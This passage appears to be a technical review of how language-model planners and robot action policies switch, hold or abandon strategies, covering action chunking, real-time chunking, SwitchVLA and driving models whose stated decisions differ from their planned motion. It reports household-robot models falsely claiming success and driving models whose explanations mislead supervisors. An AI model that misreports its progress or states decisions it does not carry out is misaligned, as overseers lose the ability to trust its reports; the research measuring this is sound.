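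Berman and colleagues removed the middle of the history from trials in which language models controlled a simulated robot arm, keeping the first ten turns and either the last twelve or the last six. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Mythos Preview kept its accuracy, and some weaker models improved, perhaps because the old material had been confusing.

Berman and colleagues conclude that models adapt mainly to the last few steps and make little use of what happened much earlier. This result may not carry over to navigation. The last few steps probably contain most of what matters for an arm picking up a plate, but a robot exploring a building may need to remember a locked door from ten minutes ago.

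When Berman and colleagues also removed the first turn, models stopped following basic conventions of the task and began to loop. A planner can apparently do without much of the history as long as it keeps the rules it started with.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues varied the number of camera images per call. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 28.6 percent of runs with one image, 57.1 percent with three and 30.8 percent with five, although the drone got about as close to its targets with five images as with three. The researchers suggest that the extra images dilute the most relevant recent information. These runs used the same five missions as the temperature test, so the figures are just as noisy.

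### Wrong beliefs about position and progress

A planner that has the robot's position wrong can choose an action that would be sensible somewhere else. Berman and colleagues had models use the camera on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to walk it once around a loop of office corridors. Every model failed. Some missed the opening to a corridor and walked past it. Others acted as though the robot had already turned into the corridor when it had not, then turned again or went the wrong way. Even after a successful turn, a model could overshoot and become confused, which usually ended with the robot walking in the opposite direction.

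The planner may have kept the same strategy throughout but lost track of which way the robot was facing, even though someone in the corridor would think the robot had given up its route. Committing more firmly to the plan would not fix this, because the robot would still carry out the correct plan from the wrong place.

Simulated tests support this explanation. When Berman and colleagues added the robot's compass heading to each camera image, navigation scores rose for every model and setting they tried. Marking the centre of the image or colouring it by distance made little difference.

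Other navigation systems show similar problems. According to *LookasideVLN* (2026), language models that steer drones without special training often misread their own path from camera video. *VLN-MME* (2025) describes an agent that reached its destination downstairs but got stuck in a loop on the staircase. In another run, the agent identified the right treadmill, moved away from it and came back before stopping.

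A model may also fail to detect that it has finished. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, a flight counts as a success only if the model declares arrival while the drone is near the target and has it in view. Qwen3.5-9B got near enough in 63.1 percent of its simulated flights but succeeded in only 21.2 percent. The smallest models tended to fly past the target and end up far away. A drone that does this can look as though it has rejected the target, but the model may just have failed to detect that it should stop.

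The opposite error is to report success too early. Shaji and colleagues told their household robot to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard and, if that worked, to swap the mug and the cube. The robot could hold only one object at a time, so it had to find a temporary place for one of them during the swap.

| Model | Put objects away | Swap two objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 runs | 44.4% of 81 runs |
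| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 runs | 100% of 16 runs |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 runs | 66.2% of 320 runs |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 runs | 75.5% of 306 runs |

The three models that failed some runs often reported success in those runs, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so every time it failed. Some runs failed because the model wrongly concluded that it had already done the task and refused to start. The robot also stored the model's reports as memories for later tasks, so a false report of success could mislead the planner in the next task. Such false beliefs lead to perseveration more than to vacillation, because the planner has no reason to change anything.

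### Answers to a scene that has changed

A planner's reply can be out of date when it arrives because it is based on an earlier picture. Suppose a drone is following a cyclist who appears on the left of the image. The model replies "turn left", but by the time the reply arrives the cyclist has crossed to the right. The drone turns away from the cyclist, and the next picture leads the model to reverse the turn. The delay causes this zigzag, since each reply was correct for the picture the model received.

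The drone benchmark shows that delay reduces success, though it does not show how often drones zigzag. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best model at reaching stationary targets in simulation, with 87.5 percent success when the target was in view from the start. It took 3.5 seconds per step, and its success rate fell to 55 percent when a visible target moved. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 took 2.0 seconds per step and reached moving targets 70 percent of the time. The targets moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second, far below walking pace.

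On a real drone, the video and radio links added to the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the target in all five flights where the target was stationary and visible at the start, but failed all ten flights with moving targets. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on drone actions answered in 0.6 seconds and succeeded in five of its ten flights with moving targets. Its training may also have helped, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

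Delay can also make a machine change strategy later than it should. The farm robot that Lima and colleagues tested checked its battery only between actions. If the charge dropped to the warning level just after the robot set off for a distant point, the robot might keep driving away from its charger until it reached that point.

The indoor robot had a related problem with old information. During a long tidying task, it put a box down on a table without rechecking the table first. The table had enough free space, so nothing went wrong, but the plan depended on a view that could have been out of date.

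### Reactions to failure

Failure is often a good reason to change strategy, and newer models are better at learning from it. Berman and colleagues gave models simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum or keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers, and let them try repeatedly. Most models did about equally well on their first attempts, with the older Opus 4 and 4.1 slightly ahead. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 pulled ahead on later attempts by revising their approach. Many of Mythos Preview's first attempts at the pendulum were already better than those of the other models.

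Each new attempt at balancing a pendulum starts from the beginning, so the model can abandon its previous method without penalty. But a drone that abandons a route halfway round a tree has to start the next one from its current position and speed. The results therefore show that newer models can find a better strategy after failing, but not that they can switch to it safely while moving.

Progress has also been uneven. On the invisible-walls task, Opus 4.6 scored 15 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 3 percent, the largest drop between the two models on any of the eleven navigation tasks. The camera image doesn't show the walls, so the model has to infer that something is blocking the direct route when the robot stops getting closer to its goal. A newer model may therefore change course readily when an image shows a mistake, but still keep trying a route that an invisible wall blocks.

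When the household robot tried to put an object in an occupied place or pick up a second object, the models usually changed the plan without human help. But Shaji and colleagues report that a model could need several failed attempts before it found a plan that worked, and on a real robot each attempt would be a physical movement.

Research on software agents helps distinguish a changed plan from a worse one. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. If an agent could not complete a step after several tries, it had one chance to repair or replace its plan. They compared the agents' plans with plans based on experts' annotations of the same tasks.

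Replanning made the agents' plans less like the human ones. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched a human step fell from 70.6 to 65.0 percent. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals with the new plans, probably because they had seen how the websites worked by then. A planner can therefore depart from a sensible first plan without getting worse, and a test that scores plans by their similarity to a human plan could penalise warranted revisions.

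The same agents often failed to react. About a third of their actions changed nothing on the page, and 10.4 percent of failures came from repeating one action more than three times. This is only indirect evidence about robots, since a web page usually doesn't change while the agent chooses its next action, and a repeated click rarely breaks anything. But it shows that the same planner can revise its plan usefully after some failures and repeat a useless action after others.

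### How often planners vacillate

No published drone test appears to count how often a language model switches strategy or reverses course without good reason. Most report whether the drone completed its task, and some add measures such as collisions, flight time or distance from the target. If one drone changes sides three times before passing a tree and another flies straight past, both count equally as successes.

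Navaratnarajah and colleagues come closest to counting how often models vacillate. They sorted failed missions by main cause and attributed 36.6 percent of GPT-5.4's failures to "drift and oscillation", compared with 6.7 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's, which suggests that models differ a good deal. But their software assigned this label when a drone used up most of its steps and made little progress. It did not count reversals, so a drone that drifted steadily in the wrong direction could get the same label as one that flew back and forth between two buildings. The figures also leave out drones that vacillated but still succeeded.

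Researchers therefore know little about how often planners vacillate, even for models whose success rates have been measured in detail. To measure this, a test would have to record the strategy behind each reply and any new information that arrived before the next one. Researchers could also send a planner the same image and history many times. The share of replies that used each strategy would give an estimate of *p* for that moment, and therefore of how likely the planner would be to switch when nothing had changed.

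## Jumps between successive action chunks in learned robot policies

A language-model planner that makes a fresh choice at every call can, by chance alone, send a drone to the left of a tree on one call and to the right on the next. A VLA can switch in the same way several times a second, and because it outputs the movement itself, the robot may jerk when it switches.

### Why robots act in chunks

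Many robot arms take a new command every 20 milliseconds, but a VLA usually takes longer than that to produce one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a delay of 321 milliseconds for the VLA OpenVLA, even after its developers had optimised it for speed. An arm that waited for the model before every command would hardly move, so the model outputs a sequence of commands at once, called an action chunk. The VLA π0.5 produces 50 commands at a time, enough for one second, and the arm typically carries out about half of them before starting the next chunk.

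*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced chunking to robots that learn by imitation, partly to limit compounding errors. Its two-armed robot learned tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control by copying a human operator. In this kind of learning, each small error puts the robot in a position slightly unlike those in its training data, which makes the next error more likely. With chunks of 50 commands, the robot makes a fiftieth as many decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

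The other reason is that people pause, and a policy (the trained model that turns what the robot senses into movements) can't determine from one image whether a pause has just begun or is about to end. A chunk can contain the whole pause. Similarly, a person who starts to reach round the left of a cup normally carries on that way, and a chunk preserves that choice of strategy until the chunk ends.

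*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that runs aboard a drone and produces a chunk of 12 waypoints ten times a second. The drone computes the next chunk while it flies the current one, because hovering to wait for each chunk would slow the flight. It completed 48 of 100 real flights to landmarks named in an instruction.

### How two good chunks make a bad movement

Human demonstrations usually contain several ways of doing a task, and a good policy learns all of them. Many VLAs generate a chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into movements over a few steps. The resulting strategy depends partly on the starting numbers. Since the model draws new ones for every chunk, one chunk can take the robot to the left of an obstacle and the next can take it to the right, even when the scene hasn't changed.

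A robot has more chances to switch strategies when it starts new chunks more often, just as it does when it calls a planner more often. If each command lasts 20 milliseconds, an arm that runs 25 commands from each chunk starts 20 chunks in ten seconds, while an arm that runs only five commands from each starts 100.

Delay makes each jump larger. In an example from Black and colleagues, a robot arm is following a chunk that passes above an obstacle when the model starts computing a new chunk that passes below it. The new chunk is ready seven steps later. By then the arm has climbed, but the next command in the new chunk is meant for an arm that has gone down. Jumping straight to that command would require a very high acceleration, unlike anything in the training data.

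Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, measured the effect with π0.5 on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They defined jerk at step *t* as

*j*ₜ = ‖*a*ₜ₊₁ − 2*a*ₜ + *a*ₜ₋₁‖

where *a*ₜ is the command at that step, so steady motion scores zero. The average was 0.195 at the boundaries between chunks and 0.094 inside them. Not all of the excess comes from changes of strategy. A new chunk can continue in the same direction but start from a slightly different place, which also causes a jolt.

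The 2023 robot smoothed its movements by temporal ensembling. The software calls the policy at every step, so several overlapping chunks contain a command for the same moment, and the robot carries out their weighted average:

*a*ₜ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *A*ₜ[*i*] / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(−*m* · *i*)

*A*ₜ[*i*] is the command for time *t* from the *i*-th chunk, counting from the oldest, and *m* sets how much more weight older chunks get. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the older of two chunks puts the gripper 8 centimetres to the left of it while the newer one puts it 8 centimetres to the right. With *m* = 0.01, the weights are 1 and 0.99, so the weighted average is 0.04 centimetres left of centre. Either chunk alone would have avoided the obstacle, but the average sends the gripper into it.

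Averaging overlapping chunks, known as ensembling, was probably safer on the original robot because its policy replaced the random input with a fixed value after training. Policies that draw new random numbers for each chunk lack that protection. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, ensembling gave the smoothest motion of any method, with a boundary jerk of 0.031, but success fell from 94.8 to 82.7 percent. Black and colleagues found that on real arms with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, ensembling caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

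### Picking the chunk that fits the last one

Bidirectional decoding avoids the average by choosing a single chunk from many. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, have the policy generate, say, 16 candidates at each step and score each of them in two ways. The first score, backward coherence, is the distance from the chunk chosen at the previous step:

*L*_B = Σ_τ ρ^τ ‖*a*ₜ₊τ(new) − *a*ₜ₊τ(old)‖

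The sum runs over the steps that both chunks cover. The factor ρ gives less weight to steps further ahead, where the old chunk is less reliable. A candidate that goes left scores well if the previous chunk went left.

Used alone, this score would also preserve a bad plan. The second score, forward contrast, therefore favours candidates that resemble the outputs of the fully trained policy and differ from those of a version saved early in training. The assumption is that actions typical of the early version are more likely to be mistakes.

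On seven simulated tasks, bidirectional decoding improved performance by a relative 32 percent over a policy that drew one new chunk at every step. Adding a form of temporal ensembling increased the gain to 46 percent, so averaging can help once the chunks follow the same strategy. When a real robot arm had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling by a string, the method succeeded at least twice as often as the alternatives.

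Drawing and scoring the candidates takes extra computation, which roughly doubled the time per decision in one test, from 13 to 26 milliseconds. That is tolerable for a small policy, but a large VLA is already slow. With 16 candidates on π0.5, Black and colleagues measured 2.3 times the delay of their own method.

### Continuing the movement already under way

That method, real-time chunking, generates a single new chunk and makes it fit the old one. The arm keeps moving while the model computes, so the next few commands of the old chunk are certain to run. The algorithm keeps those commands fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to follow on from them, much like filling in a missing patch of a photograph.

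The number of frozen commands, *d*, is the model's delay divided by the time per command. In the first version of the idea, only these commands guided the new chunk. When *d* was small, the guidance was weak and the model could still switch strategies just after the frozen part. Real-time chunking therefore also uses the later commands of the old chunk, with weights that fall towards zero:

*W*ᵢ = 1 for *i* < *d*

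*W*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ (e^*c*ᵢ − 1) / (e − 1) for *d* ≤ *i* < *H* − *s*, where *c*ᵢ = (*H* − *s* − *i*) / (*H* − *s* − *d* + 1)

*W*ᵢ = 0 for *i* ≥ *H* − *s*

Here *H* is the length of a chunk and *s* is the number of commands the robot runs between calls. With *H* = 16, *d* = 4 and *s* = 5, commands 0 to 3 have a weight of 1, command 4 has 0.71, command 7 has 0.19 and command 10 has 0.01. The last five commands lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model generates them freely. At each refinement step, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares this estimate with the old chunk and moves the new chunk closer to the old one according to these weights.

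Black and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot, using six tasks such as lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They added delays of 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds to simulate larger models or distant servers. With real-time chunking, the robot kept its speed at every delay, whereas it slowed steadily as delays grew if it paused between chunks. Real-time chunking was faster even when the researchers excluded the pauses from the timing, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes.

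However, the nudging raised the model's delay from 76 to 97 milliseconds, a drawback in a method meant to cope with delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the nudging with a change to training. The model receives the true first *d* commands of a demonstrated chunk, with no noise added, and learns to produce only the rest. Because *d* varies at random, the model learns to continue from a prefix of any length in the chosen range. When the robot is running, the prefix comes from the old chunk, and the model needs no nudging.

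The comparison of the two versions covered 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with chunks of eight commands and delays of zero to four steps. The trained version was very slightly worse at delays of zero and one step but better at delays of two or more, and its lead grew with the delay. On a real robot that folded cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions had similar success rates and speeds, and both were faster than pausing between chunks. The average delay was 108 milliseconds for the trained version and 135 for the original.

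On current robots, the trained version's main advantage is that it needs less computation. It is less flexible, because it uses only the old chunk's frozen commands and ignores the rest. Developers also have to guess in advance which delays the robot will encounter. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that methods of both kinds still lose a lot of performance when delays are long.

### A smooth join can still lead to the wrong place

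These methods make each new chunk continue the previous one. They don't guarantee that the robot keeps to one strategy for the whole task, because a chunk can start in line with the previous one and then curve towards a different goal.

*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot switching strategies between chunks when using real-time chunking. The robot had two arms and several similar bowls to stack, so it had many good ways to begin. In one run, it alternated between different bowls and between its left and right arms over successive chunks. The paper's own method, Legato, trains the model with guidance that fades gradually along the chunk. With Legato, the robot kept to one bowl and one arm.

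Stacking bowls took 52.9 seconds on average with real-time chunking and 42.7 with Legato. A pouring task took 95.1 seconds with the original real-time chunking, 81.7 with the trained version and 75.7 with Legato. Task completion scores differed much less, at 8.7 and 9.1 for the bowls. Hesitation affected these robots' speed more than their success, so a test that recorded only success would have largely missed it. However, the researchers did not count the switches, and smoother motion may explain part of the time saved.

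The way chunks are joined can also keep a robot on its old strategy for too long. Zhan and colleagues looked at individual failures in the task where their methods differed most. Without any correction, the arm could change its aim partway and drop the object, which is a harmful switch. With real-time chunking, it could miss an early grasp and then carry on as though the grasp had worked, which is perseveration. The two versions succeeded about equally often, in 91.5 and 90.8 percent of runs.

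Zhan and colleagues' own method pulls the new chunk only weakly towards the old one. It succeeded in 99.2 percent of runs on that task and 95.7 percent across all ten tasks. When they doubled the pull, the ten-task rate fell to 89.5 percent and the boundaries between chunks got no smoother.

Nothing at the join checks whether the old chunk still makes sense. *PACT-VLA* (2026) describes a way to add this check. The system prepares candidate chunks while the arm is moving, then uses a fresh observation to choose one just before the arm commits to it. Average success on three real tasks rose from 60 to 82 percent with the same π0.5 model.

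### How long to follow one chunk

The number of commands a robot runs before it replaces a chunk works like a commit window for movement. Long chunks keep the robot consistent, but it acts on an old picture. Short chunks let it react, but give it more chances to change strategy. Liu, Hamid and colleagues measured both effects with a simulated robot that pushed a T-shaped block into place, adding random disturbances to its movements:

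| Disturbance | Runs the chunk without looking again | New chunk at every step | New chunk at every step, with bidirectional decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| Medium | 26.9% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| Strong | 13.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

Long chunks performed better than short ones in a predictable world, but much worse when there were disturbances. Bidirectional decoding reduced this trade-off but did not remove it. It improved the short-chunk robot's results in every row of the table, but the robot still performed worse than with long chunks when there were no disturbances.

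The timing of replanning matters more when objects move. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 in two simulators and on a real arm that picked cubes off a conveyor belt. In both simulators, training worked best with chunks that covered about one second. The best number of commands to carry out before replanning depended on the training. One version of the policy did best with five, while a second version with more training needed 15. That second version barely moved during the first steps of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, it saw almost the same scene and repeated the slow start without ever speeding up.

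Short chunks also require the robot to compute while it moves. When the arm ran ten commands at a time and stopped to wait for the next chunk, it succeeded in 20 percent of trials. Methods that computed the next chunk during the movement succeeded in 60 to 75 percent. With only 15 to 20 trials per task or belt condition in each setting, small differences mean little, but this gap is large.

The other way around the trade-off is to make long chunks more reliable. *When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLA's chunks with human demonstrations to find where errors occur. Errors grew towards the end of a chunk, but they also spiked where the robot moved from one subskill to the next, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. The spikes were larger in longer chunks. These transitions are part of a single plan, so they are not changes of strategy. They are difficult because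 the model has to predict well in advance when the gripper should close.

The RACE method first makes a rough one-step draft of the chunk and uses it to estimate where the transitions will occur. The model then generates the full chunk with those estimates as an extra input. To create training examples, software marks where the motion changes abruptly in the demonstrations.

On VLABench, a set of simulated tasks, a model with ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 32.2 percent of runs when the robot executed 10 commands per call and in 28.1 percent when it executed 20. RACE succeeded in 34.4 and 33.0 percent, so the longer chunks reduced its success rate much less. The estimates have to be timed accurately, because shifting them by a single step cut success from 33.0 percent to between 30 and 31 percent, below the 31.8 percent the model reached without them.

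Yu and colleagues also ran 50 real pick-and-place trials per method, all with real-time chunking. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 36 percent of trials with 5 commands per call and 48 percent with 20, while RACE succeeded in 66 percent with 20. At 20 commands, RACE succeeded in nine more trials than ordinary fine-tuning, and chance could account for some of that difference. Longer chunks also cut the arm's idle time from 2.1 to 0.4 seconds, with or without RACE. But a robot that executes 20 commands before replacing them is slower to react to a hand in its way, and the researchers say that such policies need additional safeguards when used near people.

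### A new instruction with an object in the gripper

Sometimes a robot's next chunk should not continue the movement of the last one. Suppose a customer asks a shop robot for a box of biscuits, then asks for a lemon instead after the arm has picked up the box. Smoothly continuing the old movement would now be wrong, but so would going straight to pick up the lemon, because the gripper is full. The robot first has to put the box back.

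*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy for instructions that change mid-task. The policy receives camera images, the previous and current instructions, and an estimate of whether the gripper is touching an object. It then chooses one of three modes. In "forward" mode, it continues the task. If the instruction changes while the robot is holding something, it switches to "rollback" and undoes its recent movements. If the gripper is empty, it uses "advance" to move to the starting position for the new task. The researchers needed no new demonstrations of switching because they made the rollback examples by playing existing recordings backwards.

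They tested it against two other VLAs in simulation, with the new instruction arriving at different moments:

| New instruction | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | SwitchVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Before the gripper touches the object | 40.7% | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| While it is in contact | 8.3% | 11.1% | 50.9% |
| After the action | 10.2% | 13.0% | 68.7% |

On two real robot stations, π0 failed every time the instruction changed during contact, while SwitchVLA succeeded in about 95 percent of trials. The other policies often dropped the object or ignored the new instruction. Dropping a held object is clearly a failure, but the comparison somewhat favours SwitchVLA because success required the robot to deal with the first object in the way the researchers had defined, and only SwitchVLA had learned to do that.

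SwitchVLA did worse on longer sequences, completing all six tasks in about half of the trials when the instruction changed five times in a row. The design also relies on contact to judge how far a task has progressed, and on movements the robot can reverse. A robot can return a box to the table by playing the motion backwards, but it can't put a poured drink back in the bottle that way, and a drone or car at speed can't simply retrace its path.

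## When the stated decision and the motion disagree

Some driving VLAs produce a sentence, such as "slow down for the red light", as well as a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the next few seconds. A supervisor can read the sentence much more easily, but the car follows the trajectory.

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a simulated run in which a car controlled by the MindDrive model approached a pedestrian crossing the road. In five frames before the collision, the model's stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its planned trajectory accelerated. The car hit the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames. A supervisor who read only the stated decisions would have had no warning that the car was about to speed up.

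### How the words come apart from the motion

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *MindDrive* from two versions of one language model. The first picks a phrase such as "slow down", and the second turns it into a trajectory. They intended each phrase to correspond to one kind of trajectory. They then trained the model in a simulator, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a serious error such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the trajectory matched the phrase.

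Zhang and colleagues found that the speed phrases in the training text matched what the expert driver did over the next three seconds on only 40.0 percent of frames. The choice of phrase also hardly affected the motion. MindDrive generates seven candidate trajectories, one for each speed phrase, and on 86 percent of the frames the researchers examined, all seven amounted to the same decision.

The researchers compared MindDrive's stated decisions and trajectories with the expert's on recorded drives. When the decision and the trajectory conflicted, the decision was wrong in 71 percent of cases and the trajectory in 13 percent. A supervisor who relies on the text is therefore relying on the less accurate output.

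### Reading a decision back from a trajectory

Zhang and colleagues responded by building Commit2Drive, which states one of four speed decisions with a target value. The target is a stopping distance for "stop" and the speed to reach for "slow", "keep" and "accelerate". The route comes from the navigation command, so the system does not state decisions such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or right.

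A fixed rule, Φ, works out which decision a trajectory carries out. It compares the car's current speed with its speed at the end of the trajectory, normally three seconds later:

- Stop: the final speed is below 0.5 metres a second.
- Slow: the speed falls by more than 1 metre a second.
- Accelerate: the speed rises by more than 1 metre a second.
- Keep: anything else.

If a car travelling at 8 metres a second plans to reach 10, the rule classes the trajectory as "accelerate", whatever decision the model stated. The say-do gap is the share of frames on which the two differ:

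SD = (1/*N*) Σₜ 1[Φ(*a*ₜ) ≠ *d*ₜ]

Here *N* is the number of frames, *d*ₜ is the decision stated at frame *t* and *a*ₜ is the trajectory planned at that frame. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they match.

The say-do gap measures mismatches between the stated decision and the planned motion at one moment, not changes of strategy over time. A car that states "keep" on four frames in a row but plans to accelerate on all four has a gap of 100 percent, though it never switches. A car that both states and plans "stop", "accelerate", "stop", "accelerate" has a gap of zero but switches three times.

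### Training the planner to follow the decision

Commit2Drive passes the decision to its trajectory planner through a component called the Maneuver Bank, which stores a learned set of numbers for each of the four decisions. The software combines the numbers for the chosen decision with the target value and the current speed to make a code. It then derives a rough speed profile from the code and gives the code and the profile to the planner.

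A planner trained on recorded driving can still ignore the stated decision. Each recorded scene has only one decision and one trajectory, so the planner can learn to predict the trajectory from the scene alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore created a trajectory for each of the other decisions by keeping the expert's path and changing the speed along it. They excluded trajectories that would hit recorded traffic or break one of their traffic rules, which left an average of 2.67 admissible decisions per frame, including the expert's. Because the planner had to learn a different trajectory for each decision in the same scene, it could no longer rely on the scene alone.

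These extra examples mattered more than any other part of the design. Without them, the say-do gap rose from 2.0 to 25.0 percent in one comparison.

The main tests used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a driving simulator. On ten of those routes, the models compared as follows:

| Model | Say-do gap | Say-do gap, counting only whether the car will slow or stop | Stated decision differs from the motion driven |
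|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | states no speed decision | 29.4% | states no speed decision |
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 18.8% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 51.9% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 0.8% | 52.4% |

Across all the routes logged for them, the say-do gap was 83.5 percent for MindDrive and 49.3 percent for SimLingo. MindDrive's figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers counted "maintain a moderate speed" as "keep", and on 63 percent of frames MindDrive output a phrase of this kind while planning to accelerate. Accelerating to reach a moderate speed arguably doesn't contradict such a phrase. MindDrive does better on the narrower measure in the third column, which avoids this problem, but across all routes its gap was still 84 percent of what two unrelated outputs with the same frequencies would produce.

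The researchers also forced each model to state a different decision and checked whether the trajectory changed to match. Commit2Drive's trajectory did so on at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive. SimLingo's trajectory followed a forced change to the model's own commentary on 32 percent of frames, but it followed an outside instruction on 94 to almost 100 percent. A model can therefore follow outside instructions reliably even when its motion often doesn't match its own stated decisions.

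Across all 220 routes, Commit2Drive achieved a driving score of 78.50, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for infractions. It completed 55.91 percent of routes within the time limit. On the same computer, MindDrive scored 73.24 and completed 46.59 percent, though the results Fu and colleagues published for it nearly match Commit2Drive's. SimLingo, which was trained on different data, scored 85.07 and completed 67.27 percent despite its much larger say-do gap.

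The 1.8 percent figure comes from an earlier version of Commit2Drive, before a final round of practice in the simulator. That practice changed only how the system chooses decisions, not the trajectory planner, so the gap should have stayed small, but the paper doesn't report the final version's gap. It also notes that training encourages consistency without guaranteeing it. The software could apply Φ to every trajectory and catch a mismatch before the car moved, but it didn't do this in any of the tests.

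### A plan that lasts a twentieth of a second

A supervisor mainly needs to know what the car will do, and Commit2Drive's stated decisions are a much less reliable guide to that. On 52.4 percent of frames, the stated decision differed from the car's motion over the next two and a half seconds. The system makes a new plan 20 times per simulated second, so up to 50 plans can shape that motion. The car may state "stop" and plan to stop, then switch to "accelerate" on the next frame.

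Some of those replacements may be vacillation and others justified revisions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the decision changed from one frame to the next, and they leave consistency between successive decisions to future work. Their results show that Commit2Drive's words match its current plan, but not whether it keeps to a strategy.

SimLingo shows the opposite pattern. Its statements often did not match its own plan, but they described the car's later motion better than the statements of the other models in the table. The researchers do not explain why. A supervisor would probably find SimLingo's statements more useful than Commit2Drive's, even though SimLingo's say-do gap is far larger.

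### Rewarding agreement

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving VLA from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation of its decision before planning about six seconds of motion. During training, the researchers rewarded the model when the explanation and the motion agreed. Software converts the planned trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and works out the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the actions match the intended behaviour in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't identify a decision in the text.

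The researchers combined this with a reward for good explanations, which a separate AI model graded from 0 to 5, and another for safe trajectories:

| Rewards used | Explanation grade | Agreement score | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

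Rewarding only the explanation improved the text but made it agree less with the motion. A supervisor would have found the text more convincing even though it was a less reliable guide to what the car would do. The agreement reward corrected this. In one example, the original model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its planned motion stopped halfway and never resumed. After training, the planned motion completed the whole sequence.

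The agreement reward did not reduce close encounters, which went from 5.8 to 6.2 percent. They fell to 3.7 percent only when the researchers rewarded safety directly.

Even close agreement doesn't prove that the words control the motion, since a model could derive both from the same camera image. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which driving models could plan well without generating any reasoning, and which proposed that the reasoning was a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the trajectory changes too. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that the benchmark *VLADriveBench* (2026) included tests of this kind and found that reasoning shaped the actions of Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in the same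 family, but not those of ORION.

### Plans declared for a whole task

A planner can also declare a plan for an entire task and then depart from it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models choose one of four planning modes for each task:

- Predefined: write all the steps first and never revise them.
- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the rest if necessary.
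- Hierarchical: divide the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers.
- Search: write up to four plans, try each from a fresh start and pick the most promising attempt.

In one condition, the model's plan went into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent, which chose one action at a time and could ignore the plan. In another, software carried out the task in a set mode. Only one of the four benchmarks, ALFWorld, is embodied. Its tasks are household chores, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a coffee machine, but the agent acts through text commands and has no motors or momentum to deal with. The other three involve websites and software bugs.

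A rule-based verifier checked whether the free agents' actions included every declared step, in the declared order. It allowed extra actions but failed any run with a missing step. On ALFWorld, only 21.5 to 27.4 percent of runs preserved the declared plan, depending on the model. The share was 37 to 50 percent for plans of four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent for six or seven, and close to zero for longer plans. On the other benchmarks, the overall share ranged from 12.1 to 67.9 percent.

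These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the verifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The test also counts some sensible changes of plan as failures. For example, an agent that plans to get a tomato from the fridge but sees one on the counter is right to skip the fridge.

Enforcing a mode usually raised success on ALFWorld, but by very different amounts:

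| Model | Plan in the prompt only | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |

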